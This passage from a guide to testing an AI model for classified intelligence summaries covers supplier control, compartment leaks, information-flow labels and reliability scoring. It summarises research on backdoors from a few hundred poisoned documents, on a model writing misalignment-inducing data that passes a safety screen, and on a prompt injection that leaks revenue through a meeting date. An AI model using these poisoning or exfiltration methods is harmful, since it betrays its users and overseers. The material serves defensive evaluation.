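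With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be hard with a large model. But almost anybody could publish a few hundred web pages, and developers everywhere collect text from the web.

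The experiment doesn't show that somebody could as easily make Model A leave one country out of its summaries. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice once it starts. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and suppliers train them further before release.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want. They let Claude practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. A supplier's statement that it screened every document is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, at least against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

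Clarke and colleagues found in small models that some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a hidden backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting data (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, November 2026). Somebody who tested the suspect data by itself could pass it as harmless, and diluting it with good data could make the problem worse. If the unit fine-tunes Model A on a mixture of its own reports and outside material, it needs to test the resulting model, even if each part of the mixture looked safe.

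A finished model is hard to inspect for this kind of tampering. Nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and an ordinary test will reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If Model A passes 10,000 tests, the unit has good evidence about how it handles routine inputs but very little about how it responds to a phrase an adversary chose in advance. The official can ask for the supplier's training records and have testers try unusual inputs, but should also limit what the model can access, since that protection works even if the records and tests miss a backdoor.

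The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning among the risks that the department's AI security policy must cover, and notes that section 6601 of the act directs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other states. An official with access to the NSA should ask for the current version of that guidance.

### Who can change the model or switch it off

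If Model A runs in its supplier's cloud, the supplier can replace the weights, adjust the filters or close the account. On an isolated Secret network, somebody has to carry each change in as a file, and the unit can refuse it. The contract sets out the supplier's rights, while the network diagram and the list of administrator accounts show what the supplier is able to do. A better check than reading these documents is to have engineers cut every link to the supplier and see whether the model keeps working past the date when its licence would normally renew.

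The unit should take cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the filters and the standing instructions before and after each update, whatever the White House's AI memorandum requires about government approval. An isolated network lets the unit choose when to accept a new version, but it doesn't make that version trustworthy.

Governments can also interrupt a supplier's models. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to restrict some Chinese technology companies, while the Chinese government was considering export limits on its own country's AI. A downloaded copy would still run after either step, but its user might never receive the next version.

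### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The last check is on what the contract forbids. Anyone can read the terms, but there is much poorer evidence about what will happen if the two sides disagree about them, as Anthropic and the department did in early 2026.

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Both sides have a serious argument. Courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a commander can't risk discovering during an operation that a supplier takes a stricter view. But a model may still do a lawful task badly, and the company that built it may know that better than the buyer.

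When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while section 4713 of title 41 uses the wider phrase "any person", a distinction Anthropic (2026) draws in its appeal brief. Challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The two cases have gone in opposite directions.

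| | Title 10 designation | Title 41 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | The judge blocked it on 26 March while the case continued | The judges refused on 8 April to pause it |
| Main ruling | In August the court found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | On 25 September the judges upheld it by 2 to 1 |
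| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) covers the first rulings in both cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports the September ruling and the request for a rehearing. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

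In April, MeriTalk reported, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI during a war, and found that the balance favoured the government. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's side replied that the department could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also reports the company's warning that the principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. The label affects more than the department's own purchases, because it stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

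After the California court ruled, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The September majority then accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. So Anthropic's win in California doesn't allow the unit to use Claude. While the title 41 designation stands, an authorising official has to follow it, even if they disagree with it.

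### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026. The company says it won't support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two restrictions closely resemble Anthropic's. But the contract also gives the department the right to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which the department had asked Anthropic to allow.

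The contract reconciles the two mostly by referring to existing law. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A critic could say this adds little to what was already forbidden. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. OpenAI also relies on its control of the safety stack, and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Without seeing the whole contract, an official can't tell how a court would read it.

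Under its arrangement, OpenAI can also influence its model while the military depends on it. The September majority treated this kind of ability as a risk in Anthropic's case. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation. The two companies may differ more in whether the department trusts them than in what they could technically do.

### Security, continuity and permitted use

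The phrase "supply chain risk" runs together three questions that the unit needs to answer separately.

A model is a security risk if somebody could make it work against its users, by tampering with its training, altering it later or extracting data. Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses is weak evidence of such a risk. Technical access by Anthropic to a running copy of Claude would be much better evidence, and the unit should ask every supplier about such access, including those on good terms with the government.

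Continuity is about whether the model will still be available next year. Who was right in the dispute hardly matters here, because offices that relied on Claude for classified work had to replace it, just as they would have if Anthropic had gone bankrupt. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The unit can prepare by testing a second company's model on the same past reports.

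Permitted use depends on the task and on who is doing it. A morning summary of reports on foreign armies falls under neither of Anthropic's restrictions, though a summary that tracked Americans might. In March OpenAI added that the department's own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before they could use its services. An intelligence unit could therefore have no right under the existing contract to use a model that is secure and available. Before the unit pays for any tests, it should describe the morning summary and its readers to the supplier and get written confirmation that the contract covers both.

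## Testing whether the model keeps information within its permitted bounds

Once the supplier has confirmed that its contract covers the morning summary, the unit can start testing version 3 of Model A. It makes sense to test for leaks first, because the unit can correct a bad summary but can't undo a leak. A model can pass information to the wrong reader in four ways. It can repeat text it memorised in training, carry information from one user's session into another's, answer from documents that the search should never have fetched, or follow a hidden instruction to send data out. A model that leaked on purpose would need different tests, which come later.

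### No reading up and no writing down

Security engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, when the US military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model of such a machine. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains the two main rules of the finished version:

- **No reading up.** A user, or a program working for that user, may read a document only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the document's level and covers all its compartments.
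- **No writing down.** A program working at one level may not write to a place with a lower level or fewer compartments.

The second rule exists mainly because of software. The government vets an officer and can trust her not to copy a Secret paragraph into a public notice, but a faulty program could copy it without her noticing.

The rules treat each label as a level *L* and a set of compartments *C*. Anything made from two documents takes the higher level and all the compartments of both:

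(*L*₁, *C*₁) + (*L*₂, *C*₂) = (the higher of *L*₁ and *L*₂, *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂)

Suppose the unit handles two compartments, RIVER and HARBOUR. If Model A combines a Secret RIVER report with a Confidential HARBOUR report, the result is Secret and belongs to both compartments, so only people with access to both may read it.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a certain output of ordinary software doesn't depend on a certain input, but nobody can yet do that for a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), one can only assume that a model's output carries every label attached to its input. For example, Model A might read a Secret report that a bridge is under surveillance and then, in the same session, draft an unclassified travel note that recommends the ferry. The note contains no Secret words, but its recommendation still reveals something about the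 report. Every later output is suspect for as long as the model retains the report. Text in the model's context remains until the session ends, text in a saved memory can remain for months, and text in the weights remains for as long as anyone uses that version.

### Text memorised in training

Training makes a model more likely to output the passages it has read, and some become so likely that the model reproduces them word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which uses a training passage of 100 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

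A model's output can match a training passage that the model hasn't memorised. If every report ends with the same legal notice, any model that has seen a few such notices elsewhere could complete it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore measures how readily the model produces similar text that it never trained on, and counts a training passage as extracted only if the model is clearly more likely to produce it.

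Commercial models can memorise very long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tried to recover fourteen books from four such models, usually starting from a book's opening words. They extracted two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so a report that appears only once should be harder to recover. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model doesn't contain the report, since extraction tests find only part of what a model has memorised.

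Model A's maker never had the unit's reports, so this route matters little unless the unit fine-tunes the model on them. If it does, the testers should ask the model factual questions about the reports as well as prompting it to complete passages from them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, point out that a fine-tuned model can paraphrase a confidential document it hasn't memorized word for word.

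Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also explain why the usual defences are inadequate. A filter on the answers can catch a phone number, but it can't detect whether an answer comes from a document that the user isn't permitted to read. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, gives a mathematical guarantee, but mainly for single records. With a privacy setting of ε, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, and *k* related records by a factor of at most *e*^(*k*ε). At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one report, but about 485 million for twenty reports on the same source, which is too high to give any protection. The only complete defence is to leave the reports out of the training data.

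### Context and memory that users share

Many assistants save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group that shares an agent. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a common "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished project. This leak happens without an attack, while the agent is working as its designers intended.

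*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of leak with 265 workplace tasks, such as assigning jobs and planning hospital discharges. The researchers recorded which team members could see each fact, instructed eight models to protect privacy, and counted a fact as leaked if it reached the wrong person's agent in any of three runs. When each user had a separate agent without saved memory, each model leaked between 10% and 34% of the hidden facts.

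Saved memory made the leaks worse. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, adding a mix of private and shared memory raised the leak rate from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. With memory, the agents also gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, so users would probably want it on.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at which facts a single agent wrongly used when it had access to everything. It used 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, 36% of private details attached to a relevant fact, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. A tester who plants a secret unrelated to the question, such as somebody's birthday in a test about troop movements, will therefore find very little misuse.

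Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that was supposed to stop low-trust agents from reading another group's records. When an agent requested a record by its number, the service checked only which organisation the agent belonged to, so every test request succeeded. After engineers fixed the check, the service refused all 36 improper requests and allowed all 36 proper ones. Testers should therefore request records directly as well as asking the assistant about them.

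This kind of fault is easier to fix than a model's poor judgement. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with invented users in which any one of three measures blocked leaks from a pooled memory: keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership just before the model reads an entry. The unit could keep separate stores for RIVER and HARBOUR and delete the context after each session.

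### Searches that ignore access rights

A document search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a passage from a HARBOUR report may be the best match for a RIVER analyst's question. Unless the search also checks access rights, it will pass that text to the model, which will probably use it.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested access limits at the software company Red Hat, using three invented departments with 100 documents each. They asked 300 questions, each from one department's account about another department's documents. Without an access filter, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage. With the filter, none did. The filter also held against 90 questions containing prompt injections, because it is ordinary software that runs before the model reads anything, so the wording of a question can't change it.

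The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Some databases apply it only after searching everything, and they can miss permitted passages when the store is large. In a store of 100 passages, such a database put all the right ones in its top five results. In a store of 50,000, it found only 0.2% of them, because other departments' documents had filled the list before the filter removed them. For the unit, this would keep the secrets safe but leave important reports out of the summary, and the analysts would think little had happened that morning. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid the problem.

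Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on correct document labels, and it doesn't cover anything in the model's weights. If a clerk files a HARBOUR report under RIVER, the filter will deliver it to every RIVER analyst. The unit should therefore check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Hidden instructions that send data out

Prompt injection can make an agent leak data through tools it is permitted to use. In an attack that Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate, an outsider called Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. He hides an instruction in the email to look up a project's revenue and use the number of millions as the day of the month for the meeting. Alice's assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

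A human reviewer or a text filter would probably miss this. The rule against writing down would stop it, because the assistant couldn't write to Bob at all after reading a file he isn't allowed to see, however harmless the draft looked. Bhatt and colleagues propose a similar check before the assistant reads a document. If anyone who will receive the reply isn't allowed to read the document, the software leaves it out or asks Alice.

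To test an agent for this, the unit can hide instructions in reports and emails, put a false secret within the agent's reach, and give it a working send tool that delivers only to a test mailbox. The testers should record whether the agent looked up the secret, whether it tried to send it, and whether the secret arrived in any form, including in a code like Bob's.

The tests also need to run across several sessions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks in which an agent saves hidden content one day and acts on it later, during an unrelated request. Leading agents were vulnerable to these attacks even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction. They were most vulnerable when the content was in a reusable skill, a saved procedure for a particular job.

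Some defences don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a controlled version of the shell, the command line through which many agents run programs and handle files. The researchers tested it against 19 prompt-injection attacks, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after reading the hidden text. None of the attacks succeeded.

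In the unit's first plan, Model A has no tool for sending information, which prevents most leaks of this kind. But its summaries still go to a list of readers. If the software lets the model read both HARBOUR and RIVER material, a hidden instruction in a captured document could make it include a HARBOUR detail in a summary for RIVER analysts.

### Labelling the output

The simplest way to apply the rule against writing down is to give everything a model produces the highest classification level and all the compartments of the material it has read. An official can enforce this without understanding the model. It suits the morning summary, which is drawn from Secret reports and goes to readers cleared for Secret.

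Giving the model's output the highest classification of anything it has read works badly when the unit needs to share something more widely. A paragraph based entirely on newspaper articles becomes Secret if the model read one Secret report first. Compartments further reduce the number of people who can read the output. If eight of the unit's twelve analysts have access to RIVER, seven have access to HARBOUR and three have both, only those three may read a summary that draws on both compartments.

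The alternative is information-flow control, in which software tracks the label of each piece of information through the system and checks that label before anything leaves. According to *SPA* (2026), an earlier system called FIDES keeps a combined label for everything its main model has read and checks each tool call against that label. The label also records whether the text came from a trusted source, so the software can stop an anonymous web page from triggering a sensitive action.

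Kim and colleagues track labels more finely. Their software monitors which files each command opens and determines who may read all of them. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one file, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may receive a result based on both. The software holds back changes to files until it has checked them, blocks network requests that break the rules, and prompts a person about anything it can't show to be safe.

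| Tasks | Change in tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-style tasks | Down 7.9 percentage points | Down by a factor of 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Down 9.7 percentage points | Down by a factor of 22.5 |

The baseline is an agent in a loosely restricted environment that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. The drop in requests is valuable because people stop reading them when they get too many. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the number of requests grows.

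Kim and colleagues discuss a policy that would let software send data to an unauthorised reader as long as no untrusted text had influenced the decision. A company might accept that for its own files, but software on a Secret network should refuse to send data to an unauthorised reader for any reason.

Tracking is also prone to "label creep", in which sensitive labels spread until the system blocks harmless work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on thousands of random tasks and measured how many steps involved a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could message each other directly, when there were more agents, and when only a few agents handled the sensitive tools. However, no arrangement stopped the spread, and large teams were harder to monitor, since five agents that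 can all message each other have 10 links and twenty have 190. The simulation contained no language model, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work a real team would lose.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another remedy, in which one model plans the work without seeing the untrusted text and a second model reads that text in isolation. The planner doesn't need to read the second model's summary to have the software file it. This keeps the planner's label low, but it also prevents the planner from changing its plan because of something in the report, and much of an analyst's job is noticing things that call for such a change.

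*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much each source contributed to an answer. These could help a company decide what to review. They fit classified work less well, because the rules don't permit an analyst to receive even a small part of a secret they aren't authorized to see.

Someone has to decide when a label can be lowered. Computer scientists call lowering a label declassification, but in government only an official with the right authority can declassify information. Before releasing the newspaper paragraph, a reviewer would have to confirm that it contains nothing from the Secret report, and Bob's email shows how hard that can be. It is easier to run separate sessions, so that the model writes the unclassified paragraph before it reads anything Secret.

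### Whether fine-tuned weights are classified

MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder says the department would keep ownership of the data, require clearances for company staff who saw it, and try unclassified data first. Until now, companies' models have processed classified data on secret networks without being trained on it.

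Weights trained on Secret reports are probably Secret themselves, and Britain's defence ministry already treats its own models that way. Under the White House order on classified information, material that restates classified information is still classified, whatever its physical form. Weights from which someone can extract parts of a Secret report seem to fit that description. The order doesn't mention model weights, so an agency could argue that a light fine-tune for house style contains no information worth protecting. But the agency would have trouble proving this, because failing to extract classified information doesn't show that the weights contain none.

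Compartments make the problem harder. Bhatt and colleagues propose that an organisation give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training set. Under this rule, if the unit trained Model A on both RIVER and HARBOUR reports, only three of its twelve analysts could use the model. If the unit trained it on RIVER reports alone, eight could. For all twelve to use the model, the training set could include only reports that all twelve may read, which might leave little worth learning.

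Microsoft sells a tool, Copilot Tuning, that looks for a good compromise by finding a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. But access rights change, and Bhatt and colleagues leave that problem for future work. When an analyst leaves RIVER, the unit can block her from the model. If the unit discovers that one training report belonged to a third compartment, it has to withdraw the model from anyone without access to that compartment and probably retrain it.

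### Models with built-in access control

Researchers have tried to make one fine-tuned model serve people with different access rights. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods that fine-tune only a small number of weights, and tests them on five public datasets. It also proposes a measure called "access advantage" for checking whether the controls work. One version of the measure uses attacks that try to tell whether particular data was in the training set, and another uses differences in how useful the model's answers are.

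A common approach is to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the main model, on each body of data. For a HARBOUR analyst, the software would load the HARBOUR adapter but not the RIVER one. As long as the software loads the right adapter, this protects RIVER almost as well as a separate model would, because nothing learned from RIVER reports is in use. An analyst with access to both compartments could load both adapters, and the answers she gets would then belong to both compartments.

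Other methods leave all the knowledge in the model and try to control when the model reveals it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions, without further training. A simpler method tells the model the user's role and relies on it to refuse requests outside that role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cautions that models may seem to respect such limits but fail with real data or more detailed rules.

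A model that usually refuses may be good enough for a company's holiday policy, but for compartmented information the unit should require that the forbidden material be absent from the session. Rewording a request may get past a model's refusal, but it can't recover a report that isn't in the session.

### Unclassified facts that add up to a secret

Filters and labels both miss leaks in which unclassified facts become classified when combined. Suppose a unit's open files contain a fuel order for a small port, a hotel booking for six divers and a notice closing the coast road for one night. Each is harmless alone, but together they could reveal an operation. A label tracker would combine three unclassified labels and label the answer unclassified.

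Language models are good at connecting separate pieces of information. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), agents revealed facts by combining records stored separately in their memory. The results suggest that agents sometimes disclosed less only because the search missed relevant records. A better search could therefore lead agents to disclose more, even if it respected everyone's access rights.

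To test whether the model reveals classified information by combining unclassified records, the unit can take small sets of records that its classification guide treats as classified in combination, ask ordinary questions that touch on them, and count how often the answer states the classified fact. The main defences are to limit what one session can search and to have a trained person review answers based on many sources. On the Secret network, everyone is cleared to see unclassified records that together become Secret. The danger there is an answer that belongs at Top Secret or in another compartment.

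### A test with two compartments

Suppose the unit wants to know whether RIVER and HARBOUR can share Model A. It could compare three arrangements. In the first, each compartment has its own copy of the model, library and memory. In the second, both compartments use one unmodified model, and a filter limits each analyst's searches to their own compartment's library. In the third, they share one model fine-tuned on both compartments' reports.

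The testers write 200 false RIVER records, each with a detail that nobody could easily guess, such as an invented courier who changes trains at a named station on Tuesdays. They choose 100 at random to plant and keep the other 100 out of the system as controls. They put the planted records in the RIVER library for the first two arrangements and in the training data for the third. They use a test copy of the system and keep a register of the false records so that no analyst acts on them.

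The planted records should look relevant to the questions, since Gupta and colleagues found that models mostly leak what seems relevant. They also shouldn't look like a test. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hid private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form". It separately counted how often the agent opened a planted file and how often a fact reached another user's memory. The unit should keep the same two counts, because access control has failed if a planted record enters a HARBOUR session, even if it doesn't appear in the answer.

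A tester with a HARBOUR account then tries to get at each of the 200 records in four ways:

1. Ask a normal work question for which the record would be useful.
2. Ask for the detail directly.
3. Give the first half of the record and let the model continue.
4. Give the model a HARBOUR document with a hidden instruction to find the record.

That makes 800 attempts for each arrangement. The number needed depends on how rare a leak the official needs to rule out, which is decided when the tier is set.

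Two further checks show whether the test works. The testers should confirm that a RIVER account can get the planted details, because otherwise a HARBOUR account's failure to get them proves nothing. They should also switch off the search filter once and confirm that the planted records then appear.

Suppose the HARBOUR account extracts details from 9 of the 100 planted records and 1 of the 100 controls from the fine-tuned model. The model must have guessed the control, so about one of the nine is probably a guess too, and the other eight look like real leaks. Suppose the account gets 1 planted detail and 1 control with filtered search. The planted detail then also looks like a guess, but testers can settle this by checking the logs to see whether the planted record ever entered the session.

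| Arrangement | How a RIVER record could reach HARBOUR | What a result of no leaks would show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Shared logs or an administrator's mistake | Strong evidence, since the two sides share almost nothing | More computing power, and no links between the compartments |
| Filtered search | A wrong label, a faulty filter or shared memory | Good evidence if engineers have also inspected the filter | Labels to maintain, and possibly missed reports |
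| Shared fine-tuned model | Any question that draws it out of the weights | Weak evidence, since another wording might succeed | Only three analysts may use it under Bhatt and colleagues' rule |

Another drawback of the fine-tuned arrangement is that engineers would have to discard the test model, along with its false records, and train a clean one, so the unit would be using a version that nobody had tested.

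The testers should also give each arrangement the same set of real work questions, because separation lowers accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one agent that saw everything with a separate agent for each user, the share of tasks done correctly fell from 83% to 71% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 76% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Those agents had to ask each other for facts, so the loss should be smaller for RIVER analysts who mostly need RIVER reports.

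For this unit, filtered search with unmodified weights looks best, with separate memories and a fresh session for each summary. The three analysts with access to both compartments could have a joint session, whose summaries would go only to them. If engineers can't fix any faults found in the filter during the inspection, the unit should pay for separate copies.

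## Testing whether the model does the work reliably

Filtered search can keep RIVER reports away from HARBOUR analysts, but the summaries that the right analysts receive may still be wrong. The unit needs to know how often version 3 of Model A makes errors in these summaries and how serious the errors are. The defence department's AI test manual excludes language models, and most public benchmarks measure other tasks, so the unit will have to write much of this test itself.

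### Turning the morning summary into a test

"Summarise the reports accurately" is too vague to test. A better definition would be to write a two-page summary of one morning's reports that includes every development readers may need to act on that day, keeps the sources' doubts and adds nothing that the reports don't contain. An analyst can check a summary against this definition line by line.

The unit then lists the errors that would do it the most harm. Suppose a report reads, "A source with indirect access said the 4th Brigade may move to the port by Friday."

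| Error | What the summary might contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The brigade may move with 40 tanks | A planner may prepare for tanks that no report mentions |
| Lost caveat | The brigade will move by Friday | A possibility has become a plan |
| Misplaced confidence | The brigade will almost certainly move | One source with indirect access can't support that judgement |
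| Swapped name | The 14th Brigade may move | Readers watch the wrong brigade |
| Merged claims | Two sources report the move | The second source reported only fuel deliveries, so the claim looks better supported than it is |
| Omission | Nothing about the brigade | Readers have no reason to look for the report |

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) grades summaries of financial texts with a similar list, which has ten types of error, including reversed negations and dropped qualifiers. Recent models make such mistakes. In examples from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a GPT model reversed a finding about which of two models came closer to human summaries, and a Qwen model invented a range of figures.

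These errors shouldn't all count equally. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for military planning, weights errors by severity, lets some errors override the rest of the score, and gives no credit for fluent writing. The unit could take off one point for a wrong rank and ten for a lost caveat, and fail any summary that omits a warning of attack. Without that automatic fail, a summary that covered 39 of 40 reports correctly but left out the one with the warning would score 97.5%.

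Reports from past mornings make the best test cases. The unit should include quiet and busy days, as well as days when reports contradicted each other or were badly translated. Two analysts who haven't seen the model's output separately list the points each summary must contain, then resolve any disagreements. They can consult the archived summaries, but the analysts who wrote those may have missed something. Graders should compare each summary with the reports and ignore what happened later, because a summary can accurately convey a report that turned out to be false.

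The results also need a human baseline. Other analysts should summarise the same mornings in the time they normally get, and the graders shouldn't know who or what wrote each summary. People make mistakes even on easy work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people attempt each of 315 simple questions and dropped any question that more than one of the four had missed. A later quality check cut the set to 136, and 9% of people's answers to those were still wrong. If Model A loses one caveat in twenty, the unit needs to know how many its own analysts lose before it can judge that figure.

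Published research gives little reason to assume that a model will pass. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work on public-source intelligence, sets a standard for a verified report: every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels match the evidence, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors. No study in the review showed a language-model system meeting the whole standard. In one study, models could draft structured reports, but on the hardest task, working out who was behind a complex attack, none produced a report that analysts would accept.

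### Why a high average can mislead

Most published scores are averages over single tries. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, also measured how often 18 models got a question right every time. They expanded each of 136 questions into four versions with the same logic but different names, order or layout, and gave each version to each model six times. Their strict score is the chance that a model gets 16 tries all right, four for each version of the question. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score.

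The arithmetic for one question is short. If a model gets *c* of *n* tries right, the chance that *k* tries picked at random are all right is:

(ways to choose *k* tries from the *c* correct ones) ÷ (ways to choose *k* tries from all *n*)

When *k* = 4, a question answered correctly on five of six tries scores 5 ÷ 15, or one in three. Kelly and colleagues score a group by multiplying the results for its four questions. A model that gets one try wrong on one question and every try right on the other three is right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%, but its strict score for the group is 33%.

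Models with similar average scores can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. If Model A always misreads one format of report, testers will notice and can have an analyst summarise those reports. Occasional mistakes are harder to manage, because the model can handle a report correctly one day and get the same report wrong the next.

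The 86% doesn't estimate how Model A would do on intelligence reports, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97%. But a morning summary gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than a one-line answer does. If Model A has a 99% chance of handling each of 40 reports correctly, and its errors are independent, about one summary in three will contain a mistake.

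So the unit should run each past morning several times, then run it again with the reports in a different order, the instruction reworded, or the people and places renamed. The repeats test what the White House's AI memorandum calls reliability, and the changes test robustness. Testing only one wording would miss many failures. For each of the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, most of the groups of four versions that caused any failure did so in only one version. The test covered 18 models from three companies, and 15 of them failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, so a second vendor's model would often have made the same mistake.

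Testers also have to hold constant the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort. If the unit tests version 3 at high effort and an administrator later lowers the setting to save computing power, the test results no longer apply.

### Testing the analysts together with the model

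An error in the model's draft does harm only if nobody catches it. The unit should therefore compare summaries produced by analysts alone, by the model alone, and by analysts correcting the model's draft. It should record how long each method takes as well as the errors, since analysts who need an hour to correct a draft may be better off writing the summary themselves.

Testers can also plant mistakes in drafts based on old reports and count how many the analysts find. Suppose they plant 20 invented facts and 20 omissions, and the analysts catch 16 of the invented facts but only 2 of the omissions. The human check then works fairly well for inventions but hardly at all for omissions. The unit could easily fix much of that by having ordinary software list every report that the draft doesn't cite. Analysts who know that a draft contains planted errors will read it unusually carefully, so the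 testers should mix these drafts into several weeks of practice work in which most drafts have no planted errors.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, recommends testing "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. An analyst who accepts every draft trusts the model too much, while rewriting every line removes the benefit of using it. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations, and advises testers and operators to revise those measures together. For example, the unit might find that readers care less about a 1% error rate than about whether the errors fall in the first paragraph.

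### Advice in simulated wars

The morning summary contains no advice, but somebody will eventually ask Model A what to do about the brigade. The best recent evidence on how models answer such questions comes from simulated crises, and it shows that their advice can change even when the situation stays the same.

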